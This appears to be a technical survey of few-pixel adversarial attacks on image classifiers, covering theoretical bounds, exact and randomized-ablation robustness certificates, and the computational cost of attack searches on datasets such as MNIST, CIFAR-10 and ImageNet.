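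The bound is too weak to use at realistic sizes. For a 224×224 image with colour values around 0.5, the guaranteed total change is less than 1, so the theorem does not rule out an attack on a single colour value. The guaranteed change also grows with the image only if the network's last grid grows in step with it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance to the boundary by roughly a factor of three.

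### A theorem for every classifier

The results so far depend on how networks are built, but Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result about sparse changes that holds for any classifier, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. The theorem treats an image as a point in a cube with $N$ coordinates between 0 and 1. The paper refers to pixels, but the theorem counts colour values, so $N$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for a 224×224 image.

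Choose a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. Then, with probability at least

$$1 - 2U_c\, e^{-k^2/N}$$

either the classifier already mislabels the image, or changing at most $k$ coordinates will make it do so. $U_c$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if images of the class are spread evenly over the cube, like random noise, and it is larger if they crowd into a small part of it.

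The proof uses an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which shows that if a set fills at least half of the cube, at most a fraction $2e^{-k^2/N}$ of the cube lies more than $k$ coordinate changes away from it. The images that receive any other label together fill at least half of the cube, so images that are safe from the attack must lie in that remaining fraction. The share of a class's images that lie there is at most $U_c$ times the volume of that region, which gives the bound.

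A simple classifier shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 random black or white pixels, and the label depends on which colour is more common. In about 95% of such images, the number of white pixels is within 100 of 5,000, because random variations largely cancel. Flipping about 100 pixels, or $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, is therefore enough to change the label of these images. The theorem shows that no other way of dividing the cube into classes is much more robust.

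With $U_c = 1$, the theorem guarantees that 107 changed values are enough for 95% of images at CIFAR-10's size, and 746 at 224×224. The ratio is again seven. These are upper bounds, so they do not imply that a larger image needs more changes. A classifier whose output depended on only one pixel would satisfy the theorem at every image size while needing one change.

The more serious problem is that photographs don't resemble random noise. If every colour value in a class's images fell in one half of its range, $U_c$ would be at least $2^N$, and the bound would guarantee nothing unless the attacker could change at least about 83% of the values. If the values fell in one third of the range, the bound would guarantee nothing even for an attacker who could change all of them.

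Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how concentrated real image classes are. They used collections of vegetable seed photographs (VegSeed), food photographs (Food-30), and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to name the generator. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images and expressed the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda N}$. The average $\lambda$ was 0.80 to 1.28 at 32×32 and 2.27 to 2.91 at 96×96, depending on the collection.

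They used these estimates to show that the companion theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, about small changes spread over the whole image, guarantees nothing. The estimates also weaken the sparse theorem. Since $U_c$ is at least $e^{\lambda N}$, the bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change more than $\sqrt{\lambda}\,N$ values. That is about 90% of the values when $\lambda$ is 0.8, and more values than the image has when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The estimates are rough, since most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but the theorem would be useful only if they were far too high.

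### Is size itself the cause?

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that the number of dimensions matters by itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a $b \times b$ block and compared the best possible classifiers for the two sizes. They proved that if every classifier of the small digits is open to attack at a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, then every classifier of the large digits is open to attack at $b\varepsilon$, and vice versa. The large digits also have $b$ times the Euclidean length, so the size of the attack relative to the image stays the same.

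They remark that a similar result holds for other distances, including $\ell_0$. The larger image is more robust to few-pixel attacks. Suppose a classifier shrinks each 7×7 block to its median colour value in each channel and then applies a classifier for small images. An attacker has to change at least 25 of the 49 pixels in a block to move its median, so fooling the combined classifier takes 25 to 49 times as many pixels as fooling the small one. A network that used the repetition in enlarged images well would come close to the block-averaging law.

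In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, which measured Euclidean distance, ordinarily trained networks became less robust as the digit images grew. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the network doubled from 28×28 to 56×56 and doubled again at 112×112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

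Another experiment held the number of dimensions almost constant. A 56×56 digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes $U_c$ smaller. Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could be misleading for the same reason.

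Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided that problem by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, each on one size, and measured the smallest change that fooled them. This comes close to isolating the effect of image size, but the attack could alter every pixel.

The measure was the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. If the margin and gradient length stayed fixed, the total squared change would stay the same and the mean would fall 39-fold, whereas if the network averaged blocks, the total would rise 39-fold and the mean would not change. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size, with totals calculated from the published means.

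| Images | Fall in mean squared change, 64 to 400 pixels per side | Rise in total squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 6-fold | 7-fold |
| VegSeed | 15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| ResynthDB | over 20-fold | just under 2-fold |

The researchers conclude that larger images are easier to attack, which is true per pixel. The rise in the total matters more for a few-pixel attacker, because it suggests that the margin grew relative to the gradient. If the slopes were spread evenly, these figures would mean that an attack on an image 39 times as large has to change 8 to 17 times as many pixels.

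That range is only a rough guide, because the most robust network at one size often had a different design from the most robust at another. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the total squared change rose fivefold from the smallest to the largest images on Food-30 but fell by about 70% on ResynthDB. The same calculation then gives a wider range, from a 3-fold to a 14-fold rise in the pixel count. ResynthDB may behave differently because traces of an image generator are probably faint details that shrinking removes. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the images or the networks cause the overall trend.

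### As many changes as there are classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that, in a network with $M$ classes, changing about $M$ input values is enough to produce any label the attacker wants, regardless of image size or network depth.

The argument relies on the network being piecewise linear. An attacker chooses any $M$ input values and holds the rest fixed. Within one linear region, an $M \times M$ matrix of slopes relates changes in these inputs to changes in the $M$ class scores. This matrix is almost always invertible, so the attacker can calculate how to adjust the inputs to move the scores in any desired direction.

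The attacker then takes an image that has the desired label and traces a path from the current scores to that image's scores. Each time the path enters a new linear region, the attacker recalculates the adjustment and continues adjusting the same inputs. Only $M$ values differ from the original at the end, however many steps this takes. The method can get stuck at a boundary where the slopes on each side point back to the other, but adjusting one more input usually gets it past the boundary.

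They tested this on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer and 95.7% accuracy. By changing only the 11 pixels, out of 784, that vary most between training images, they made the network classify a 7 as any of the other nine digits, matching all ten target scores. The search failed with 10 pixels, and with 11 it took repeated attempts because many runs failed.

For colour images, the rule gives 11 values for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 1,001 for ImageNet's 1,000, which could fit into 4 and 334 pixels at three values per pixel. The increase would come entirely from the number of classes, so a 1,000-class network for 32×32 images would also need 334 pixels. But matching every score is much harder than changing the label, so the rule is another upper bound. Sparse-RS, for example, fooled an ImageNet VGG-16 on nearly every image by changing 50 pixels.

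The most important assumption is that an input can take any value. Shamir and colleagues state that their analysis does not apply directly to images, whose values have a limited range. Without that limit, an attacker could make up for dilution by changing a pixel's value further instead of changing more pixels. In the example with a margin of 2.0, where each pixel of the large image could lower the margin by 0.071, one pixel would be enough if its colour could move about 28 times as far as the valid range allows.

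The same assumption leads Shamir and colleagues to expect that adversarial training cannot prevent attacks of this kind. However, when pixels must have valid colours, training against few-pixel changes clearly raises the number of pixels needed. Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more inputs an attacker needs when values are limited.

Another part of their analysis suggests that larger images could need fewer changes. Suppose 20 flat boundaries with random slopes divide the input space into about a million cells, and the attacker wants to get from one given cell to another. Changing one input value is likely to be enough when there are more than about a million to choose from, and changing two when there are more than about 250. Each value's effect doesn't shrink as the image grows in this model, so a larger image only gives the attacker more options.

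Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, show that a classifier for two classes of random data can withstand attacks even when the attacker can set coordinates to any value. Any classifier that uses a plain weighted sum does no better than guessing once an attacker can set one coordinate freely. Their alternative discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest terms of the sum and adds up the rest, so an enormous value drops out.

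In some of their examples, the attacker's budget has a sharp threshold. Below it, a well-designed classifier loses almost no accuracy, and above it, no classifier does better than guessing. In other examples, accuracy declines gradually as the budget grows. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of random data and puts the threshold at the square root of the number of coordinates.

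The square root therefore also limits how many changed pixels the best possible classifier can withstand. This limit depends on how Delgosha and colleagues set up the data. They keep the total evidence about the label fixed as the number of coordinates grows, so without an attacker the best classifier is always wrong about 16% of the time. A sharper photograph usually contains more evidence than a blurred one, and a classifier that used it could withstand more changed pixels than this limit.

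## Proofs that no few-pixel change works

None of these theories gives a useful lower bound on how many pixels an attacker must change in a particular photograph to fool a particular trained network. Failed attacks do not give one either, because a stronger attack may succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, on a set of CIFAR-10 networks in *RobustBench*, σ-zero and PGD-$\ell_0$ failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack did.

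A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of pixels an attack must change, because it also rules out attacks that nobody has invented. Researchers have obtained few-pixel certificates with exact verifiers and with random ablation. Exact verifiers analyse an ordinary network without modifying it, but they only work on small networks. Random ablation works with large networks, but it certifies a new classifier built around the network.

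### Bounding the margin for every permitted image

An exact verifier starts by calculating a lower limit on the margin, which would be easy if the network were a single weighted sum. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, give an example with three grey pixels whose values may lie between −1 and 1. The pixels start at −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and a unit in the network computes

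$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3 = 3.95$$

Changing a single pixel can lower this sum by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, depending on the pixel. If two pixels may change, the lowest possible value is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. A verifier that lets all three change gets −12. This difference determines whether the verifier can prove that the example network's output never falls below zero. Limiting the change to two pixels gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the output, which proves it, while letting all three change gives −1, which does not.

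ReLU makes the bounds less exact because the verifier replaces its bent curve with two straight lines, one below and one above. If a ReLU's input is between −1 and 3, the upper line runs from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, it therefore allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. If the input were between −0.2 and 0.5, the error at 0 would be about 0.14. These errors build up from layer to layer, and they are larger when more pixels may change.

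Because of these errors, one calculation for the whole image usually fails. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on eight small networks, allowing one pixel to change. It proved the safety of 94 of the 97 safe images on one MNIST network, but on the CIFAR-10 network it proved none of the 61 images that an exact verifier had shown to be safe.

### Covering all the pixel sets with fewer blocks

Calzone, an exact verifier from 2023, avoids this problem by checking overlapping blocks of pixels, chosen so that every set of $k$ pixels falls inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection of blocks a covering design.

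Take an image with seven pixels and a budget of two. There are 21 pairs of pixels, but seven blocks of three are enough to cover them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each block contains three pairs, and no pair appears twice. Suppose the verifier proves six of the blocks safe but fails on {2,4,6}. The failure may be a false alarm, because the block allows three pixels to change and the limit is two. The verifier then splits the block into the pairs {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6} and checks each one, for a total of ten checks instead of 21.

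If the bound also fails on a block of exactly $k$ pixels, Calzone passes that block to a mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU as either on or off and finds the exact answer. The solver is slow, so the method is practical only if few blocks reach it.

The savings depend on the size of the blocks. A CIFAR-10 image has about 178 million sets of three pixels. A block of 20 pixels contains 1,140 of these sets, so covering them all takes at least about 157,000 blocks. With blocks of 50 pixels, the minimum is about 9,100. Real designs need more, since most blocks overlap. But larger blocks are harder to prove safe, so Calzone first tests random blocks of each size and then chooses the sizes that should take the least time. CoVerD, a later verifier by Shapira and colleagues, allows blocks of different sizes within one covering.

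CoVerD still let every pixel in a block change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this with the tighter calculation from the three-pixel example, which allows only $k$ changes within a block. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, with eight graphics processors and a five-hour limit per image, this made the robustness proofs 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

Their paper also shows that slightly enlarging the set of images a verifier considers can make its bounds much looser. Many verifiers work with convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, but the set of permitted images is not convex. The smallest convex shape that contains it is the overlap of the box of all valid colours and a shape that limits the total change, with each change measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of the pixel's range. For 20 grey pixels and a budget of two, the second shape has only about 0.002% more volume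 than the overlap. In the example above, using the second shape alone gives a lower limit of −19.15 instead of −10.6. The bound is looser because this shape has sharp corners where one pixel uses the whole budget and moves twice as far as its range allows.

### Ruling out one pixel at a time

FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also split the problem by specifying pixels that the attacker must have changed. Suppose the margin is 0.85, the attacker can change two pixels, and the calculated bounds allow pixels A, B and C to lower the margin by at most 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, with smaller limits for all other pixels. The limits for A and B add up to 0.9, which is more than the margin, so the first bound does not prove that every two-pixel attack fails.

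The verifier then considers each pixel in turn and assumes it is one of the two. If C is one of them, the total drop is at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is not enough, so no attack that uses C or any weaker pixel can work. Only the pair of A and B remains for the exact solver to check.

If up to five pixels can change in a 28×28 image, ruling out one pixel in this way eliminates about 16 billion sets of pixels. FocusBranch can combine this with covering designs by requiring a minimum number of the changed pixels to lie within a block. It first tests a sample of cases, then picks the starting point it predicts will be fastest.

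Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on up to 100 images each, allowing 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They first removed images with a known attack. For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch certified 641 of the remaining 740 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of clothing. CoVerD certified 100, and CoVerD with the tighter bounds certified 375. Part of the gain comes from FocusBranch processing many cases at once, which the other two cannot do.

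### Exact results on three datasets

Exact proofs and attacks on the same network can together bound the minimum number of pixels that must change to fool it. The table combines the two for ConvSmallPGD, a small convolutional design trained separately on three datasets. The one-pixel results are exact counts from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, and the others come from Deng and colleagues. "Fooled" means that a known attack works within the pixel budget.

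| Dataset | Images labelled correctly | Safe at 1 pixel | At 3 pixels: safe / fooled / undecided | At 5 pixels: safe / fooled / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 94 | 93 | 84 / 10 / 0 | 67 / 27 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 28×28 | 83 | 75 | 66 / 17 / 0 | 34 / 34 / 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 70 | 61 | 4 / 4 / 1 (of 9 images) | not tested |

The first two rows have the same image size and network design, yet five-pixel changes fool the network on 29% of correctly labelled digits and at least 41% of correctly labelled clothes. Image content can therefore change the minimum number of pixels needed even when size and depth are fixed. A weak search cannot explain the difference here. CIFAR-10 has the largest images of the three and the smallest share of images safe from one-pixel changes, but its pixels also have three colour values each, which may contribute. Nine images are too few to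 say much about three-pixel changes on CIFAR-10.

For one MNIST network, the proofs cover enough images to establish the exact median of the minimum number of pixels needed to fool it. The network was small and fully connected, had been trained to resist few-pixel changes, and labelled all 100 test images correctly. Attacks changing up to five pixels fooled it on 43 images, and FocusBranch proved that no such change could fool it on 52 others. Attacks changing up to six pixels fooled it on 54. Five pixels are therefore enough for at most 48 images and six are enough for at least 54, so the median is six.

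These methods have been tested on much smaller networks than those in the usual comparison. Twelve of the 13 networks have fewer than 5,000 neurons. The other has 34,688, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images, at three pixels. The first layer of the original VGG16 alone computes 3.2 million numbers for a 224×224 image. The number of blocks needed also grows quickly with image size. Covering all sets of three pixels with blocks of 50 pixels takes at least 9,100 blocks on CIFAR-10 but more than a billion at 224×224. So there is no exact lower bound, even at three pixels, to compare with the attacks on ImageNet networks.

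### Voting on mostly hidden images

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) use a different method that works with networks of any size. They make many copies of an image, hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels in each, have a network label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer. They train the network on such copies and mark hidden pixels with a special code that distinguishes them from black ones.

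An attacker who changes $k$ pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. If the image has $n$ pixels and each copy shows $r$, there are $\binom{n}{r}$ ways to choose which pixels to show, and $\binom{n-k}{r}$ of them avoid all the changed ones. The chance that a copy shows no changed pixel is therefore

$$P = \frac{\binom{n-k}{r}}{\binom{n}{r}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{r}{n-i}\right) \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k$$

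In the worst case, every copy that does show a changed pixel switches from the correct label to a wrong one. The correct label's share of the vote, $p$, then falls by $1 - P$. If it is still above one half, no other label can win:

$$p - (1 - P) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On CIFAR-10, the best setting leaves 75 of the 1,024 pixels visible in each copy. A given pixel is hidden in 92.7% of copies, and any seven given pixels are all hidden in 58.6%. An attacker who changes seven pixels can therefore switch at most 41.4% of the votes, which cannot change the prediction if the correct label had more than 91.4% of them.

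On ImageNet, the best setting leaves 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels visible in each copy. Any given set of seven pixels is completely hidden in 87% of copies, and any given set of 16 is completely hidden in 72.5%. An image is safe from 16-pixel changes if the correct label gets more than 77.5% of the vote.

Nobody can run the network on every possible copy, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 random copies. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The table gives their best medians over all the images tested, counting mislabelled images as having no certificate.

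| Dataset | Pixels shown | Median certified count | Accuracy with voting | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 45 of 784 | 8 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 | 78.25% | 93.02% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 | 61.00% | 76.15% |

The protection reduces accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, showing the classifier 150 pixels instead of 75 recovers seven of those points but lowers the median certificate from seven pixels to four.

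Marking the hidden pixels makes the certificates much stronger. Lee and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time, but it replaced pixels with random colours, so their network had no indication of which pixels were real. Levine and Feizi report that its median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet.

### The ceiling on a voting certificate

The vote also limits how many changed pixels the method can certify. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, an attacker who can affect half the copies might change the result. The limit is therefore the largest $k$ for which $P$ stays above one half, which is roughly $0.69\,n/r$. The next table compares this limit with Levine and Feizi's ImageNet results.

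| Pixels shown | Accuracy | Ceiling | Median, correctly labelled images | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 69 | 63 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 34 | 33 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 17 | 16 | 11 |

Among correctly labelled images, the medians are close to the maximum possible. For at least half of those images, the network labels nearly every copy correctly, so the certificate is limited mostly by how many pixels the copies show. Showing fewer pixels and counting only the correctly labelled images would raise the reported number from 16 to 63, but the classifier would then be wrong or undecided on almost half of ImageNet.

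A sharper calculation cannot raise this ceiling without more information about the network. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that their certificate for the winning label is the largest possible from the vote alone. For any larger budget, an attacker could fool some network with the same vote on the original image, or bring it to a tie. Their certificate improves on Levine and Feizi's only by rounding, because each label's true share must be a whole number of copies divided by the total number possible. With 75 of 1,024 pixels shown, that total has more than 100 digits, so the rounding will almost never matter.

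Their larger contribution is a certificate that the correct label stays among the top few. Suppose the correct label has 60% of the vote, its three closest rivals have 20%, 10% and 5%, and the attacker can switch 30%. The correct label could lose first place, since it could fall to 30% while the first rival rises to 50%. To push it out of the top three, however, the attacker would have to lift all three rivals to at least 30%, which takes 90% of the vote in total. They have 35% between them, and another 30% brings them to only 65%, so the correct label stays in the top three.

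On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker changes five pixels. An earlier certificate for Euclidean distance, converted to a pixel count, gave 9.0%. The 69.2% is not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because everywhere else in the few-pixel literature an attack succeeds if it moves the correct label from first place to second.

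### Certified counts on small and large images

Levine and Feizi's median rises from seven pixels on CIFAR-10 to 16 on ImageNet, a factor of 2.3 for images with 49 times as many pixels. This understates the growth, because the ImageNet classifier mislabels more images. Among correctly labelled images, the ImageNet median is 33, and the CIFAR-10 median must lie between seven, the median for all images, and the ceiling of nine, so the ratio is between 3.7 and 4.7.

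The increase comes from redundancy. Labeling a large photograph takes more visible pixels than labeling a small one, but a smaller share of the total (2% on ImageNet and 7% on CIFAR-10 at the best settings). A changed pixel therefore appears in fewer copies. If the share had been the same at both sizes, the ceiling would have been about the same too. Larger images do not guarantee an increase, since MNIST has the smallest images of the three datasets but a slightly higher median than CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi suggest that each CIFAR-10 pixel carries more information about the label because the pictures are complex and have low resolution.

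Depth seems to matter little. The ImageNet classifier used a 50-layer ResNet and the CIFAR-10 one used 18 layers. When Levine and Feizi tried 50 layers on CIFAR-10, the share of 75-pixel copies the network labelled correctly rose only from 74.1% to 75.2%. They did not calculate certificates for the deeper network, but such a small gain would probably not have raised them much.

These lower bounds are not directly comparable with the upper bounds from attacks, because the two describe different classifiers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, explains that methods of this kind turn the model into a smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier. The network inside it has no guarantee when given a complete photograph.

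Levine and Feizi compare their certificates with an attack on MNIST. They take their median certificate of eight pixels as evidence of a tight bound, because the attack needed a median of nine pixels on an ordinary network. The same attack needed 31 on their voting classifier, in a test on 275 images. The gap between proof and attack is therefore much wider for that classifier, though some of it may be because the attack is weak.

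Such a comparison can be misleading, because two results on CIFAR-10 would contradict each other if they described the same classifier. GRS fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on 77% of its correctly labelled images by changing three pixels, while the voting classifier built from a ResNet-18 is certified against changes to seven pixels on at least half of all test images.

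## What the search costs

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle ordinary ImageNet networks, so most pixel counts for large images come from attacks. The reliability of those counts depends partly on how much searching the attacker can do.

### Counting the candidates

An attacker who uses only the eight extreme colours has 8,192 one-pixel candidates to test on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on a 224×224 image. To change $k$ of $n$ pixels, the attacker chooses $k$ positions and then one of the eight colours for each, so the number of candidates is

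$$\binom{n}{k}\,8^k$$

For two pixels on CIFAR-10, there are 1,024 choices for the first position and 1,023 for the second. Their order doesn't matter, so there are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. With 8 colours to try per pixel, each pair has 8 × 8 = 64 colourings, for a total of about 33.5 million candidates.

| Pixels changed | Candidates at 32×32 | Candidates at 224×224 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
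| 1 | 8,192 | 401,408 | 49 |
| 2 | 33.5 million | 80.6 billion | 2,400 |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 285 million |

The larger image has close to $49^k$ times as many $k$-pixel candidates, because each pixel has 49 times as many possible positions. At 10,000 network runs per second, testing every one-pixel candidate would take less than a second on a CIFAR-10 image and 40 seconds on the larger image. Testing every two-pixel candidate would take 56 minutes on the CIFAR-10 image and 93 days on the larger one. Testing every five-pixel candidate would take about a million years on the CIFAR-10 image.

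Allowing all 256 levels per channel multiplies the one-pixel counts by about two million, to 17 billion for the smaller image size and 842 billion for the larger. The larger count is still 49 times the smaller.

An attacker needs only one candidate that works, so the share of successful candidates matters more than the total. If 10 of the 8,192 candidates on a small image change the label, random guessing takes about 820 tries on average. On a large image with 401,408 candidates, it also takes about 820 tries if 490 of them change the label, but about 40,000 if only 10 do.

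With several pixels, a search can also build up a good set step by step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a formula for a search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. Suppose that $\gamma$ of the image's $n$ pixels are helpful, the attack changes $k$ pixels at once, and $j$ of those are already helpful ones. A swap is an improvement if it restores one of the $k-j$ unhelpful pixels and changes one of the $\gamma-j$ remaining helpful ones. The expected number of steps to the next improvement is therefore

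$$\frac{k\,(n-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}$$

With 20 changed pixels and 50 helpful ones on CIFAR-10, finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps and finding the tenth takes about 45 more. The first ten take about 300 steps in total, far fewer than the 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 positions. Image size affects the formula only through $n-k$, the number of unchanged pixels, which is 50 times as large for a 224×224 image.

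The shortcut fails for two pixels that work only as a pair, because the search has to find both at once.

### How size and depth affect the running time

The running time is roughly the number of network runs multiplied by the time each run takes. A larger image can increase both. A deeper network makes each run slower but doesn't directly affect the number of candidates, which depends only on the image.

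The amount of arithmetic in a convolution is proportional to the area of the grid. By a count from the layer sizes, VGG16's 13 convolutional layers perform about 313 million multiplications for a 32×32 image and 15.3 billion, or 49 times as many, for a 224×224 one. The larger image also has 49 times as many one-pixel candidates, so testing them all takes about 2,400 times as much arithmetic. VGG19's three additional convolutional layers increase the arithmetic per run by only about 27%.

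The number of pixels that must change is a third factor in how long the search takes, and its effect depends on the method. A search that adds pixels one at a time takes longer with each pixel it adds. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) and other attacks that fix the number of pixels in advance change all $k$ pixels from the start, so a larger $k$ adds little work to each step and may let the attack succeed sooner.

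Gradients make the number of pixel positions matter much less. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a gradient calculation as two network runs, in addition to the run that produces the scores, so the equivalent of three runs gives the attacker a slope for every pixel. Testing each pixel separately in just one colour would take 1,024 runs on a CIFAR-10 image and 50,176 on a 224×224 image. The slopes often predict the effect of a full pixel change poorly, so the attacker must still test the most promising changes.

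### Queries used by the one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues report that their differential evolution attack used an average of 12,400 queries to produce a successful image against NiN, 16,000 against AllConv and 20,000 against VGG16, all CIFAR-10 networks. The average was 25,600 for AlexNet, which takes 227×227 images. With 400 candidates per generation, these averages correspond to 31, 40, 50 and 64 generations.

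The average number of queries for AlexNet is only 28% higher than for VGG16, although AlexNet's images have 50 times as many pixels. But these averages cover only successful attacks, and 84% of the attacks on AlexNet failed. With 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, a successful attack could use at most about 40,000 queries, whatever the image size. If every failed attack used the full 40,000, the attack on AlexNet took about 37,700 queries per image, or 235,000 for each image it fooled.

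The averages also include queries made after the label had changed. On AlexNet, the search continued until the probability of the correct class fell below 5%. With 1,000 classes, another class can become the most probable long before that.

Each Kaggle CIFAR-10 image was also allowed more queries, up to 360,000 across nine targeted searches, compared with up to 40,000 in a single untargeted search for each AlexNet image. This difference probably explains little of the gap in success rates, since the two approaches gave similar results on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

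The paper is inconsistent about the query limit. Its settings imply 40,000, but its comparison with random search gives 80,000. Evaluating the 400 existing candidates again in each generation would bring differential evolution to 80,000, but the paper defines the number of evaluations as the population size times the number of generations, which gives 40,000. The reported averages are below both limits, so they don't show which one applied.

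The reduced settings for the original test set allowed 15,000 queries. That is fewer than the average successful attack used on AllConv or VGG16 with the Kaggle images, but almost twice the number needed to test every pixel in all eight extreme colours.

### Seconds per pixel with reachable sets

Yang and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel attack takes about 2 seconds per pixel on their CIFAR-10 network and 25 seconds on VGG16. The times in the table are these figures multiplied by the number of pixels.

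| Pixels processed | CIFAR-10 network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 20 | 40 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 50 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 20 minutes 50 seconds |
| Every pixel once | 34 minutes | 14.5 days |

The attack's total time is the time per pixel multiplied by the number of pixels. If an attack needs five pixels on the CIFAR-10 network and 40 on VGG16, it takes 10 seconds on the first and 1,000 on the second, because each pixel takes 12.5 times as long and there are eight times as many pixels. The networks differ in both image size and depth, so these times do not show how much each contributes to the longer time per pixel.

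Calculating every pixel's reachable set and picking the best one would take too long. On VGG16, choosing the first pixel this way would take two weeks (last row of the table), and the attacker would have to start again for the second because the image would have changed.

These times are for the fast version of the calculation. Yang and colleagues also timed both versions for one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image at different values of ε, the maximum amount each colour channel can change.

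| ε | Fast version | Exact version | Parts in the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.3 seconds | 48.7 seconds | 42,931 |
| 0.06 | 5.2 seconds | 765.5 seconds | 766,849 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 seconds | 2,930.1 seconds | 2,722,864 |

The exact version produces roughly 900 to 1,000 parts per second, so its running time depends mostly on how often the layers split the set. Increasing ε from 0.02 to 0.10 makes the box of permitted colours 125 times as large and produces 63 times as many parts. The fast version takes about the same time at every range because it discards most of the splits. It takes 5 seconds, longer than the 2 seconds reported for the attack, perhaps because the researchers divided the work differently between processors.

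In the exact tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the calculation reached its one-hour limit on four images at ε = 0.10 and eight at ε = 0.15 without finding a wrong label or proving that there was none. NNV, an older tool that also calculates exact sets, took about five times as long at ε = 0.01 and exceeded 128 GB of memory at wider ranges.

### Attacks timed on the same hardware

Running times from different studies are hard to compare because the hardware and software differ. Modas and colleagues avoided part of this problem by timing three attacks on the same type of graphics processor, a GTX Titan X. The table gives the average seconds per image for SparseFool, the older gradient attack JSMA, and the one-pixel attack with a rising pixel budget.

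| Dataset | Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.14 | 0.66 | 310.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 0.34 | 6.28 | 102.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 8.73 | 167.4 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 5.09 | not run | not run |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 4.94 | not run | not run |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 8.07 | not run | not run |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 10.07 | not run | not run |

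On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was about 300 times as fast as the one-pixel attack against VGG-19 and 240 times as fast against ResNet-18. It also used about a hundredth as many queries. But the one-pixel attack changed about one-seventh as many pixels, so its longer search gave a much better estimate of the minimum number needed.

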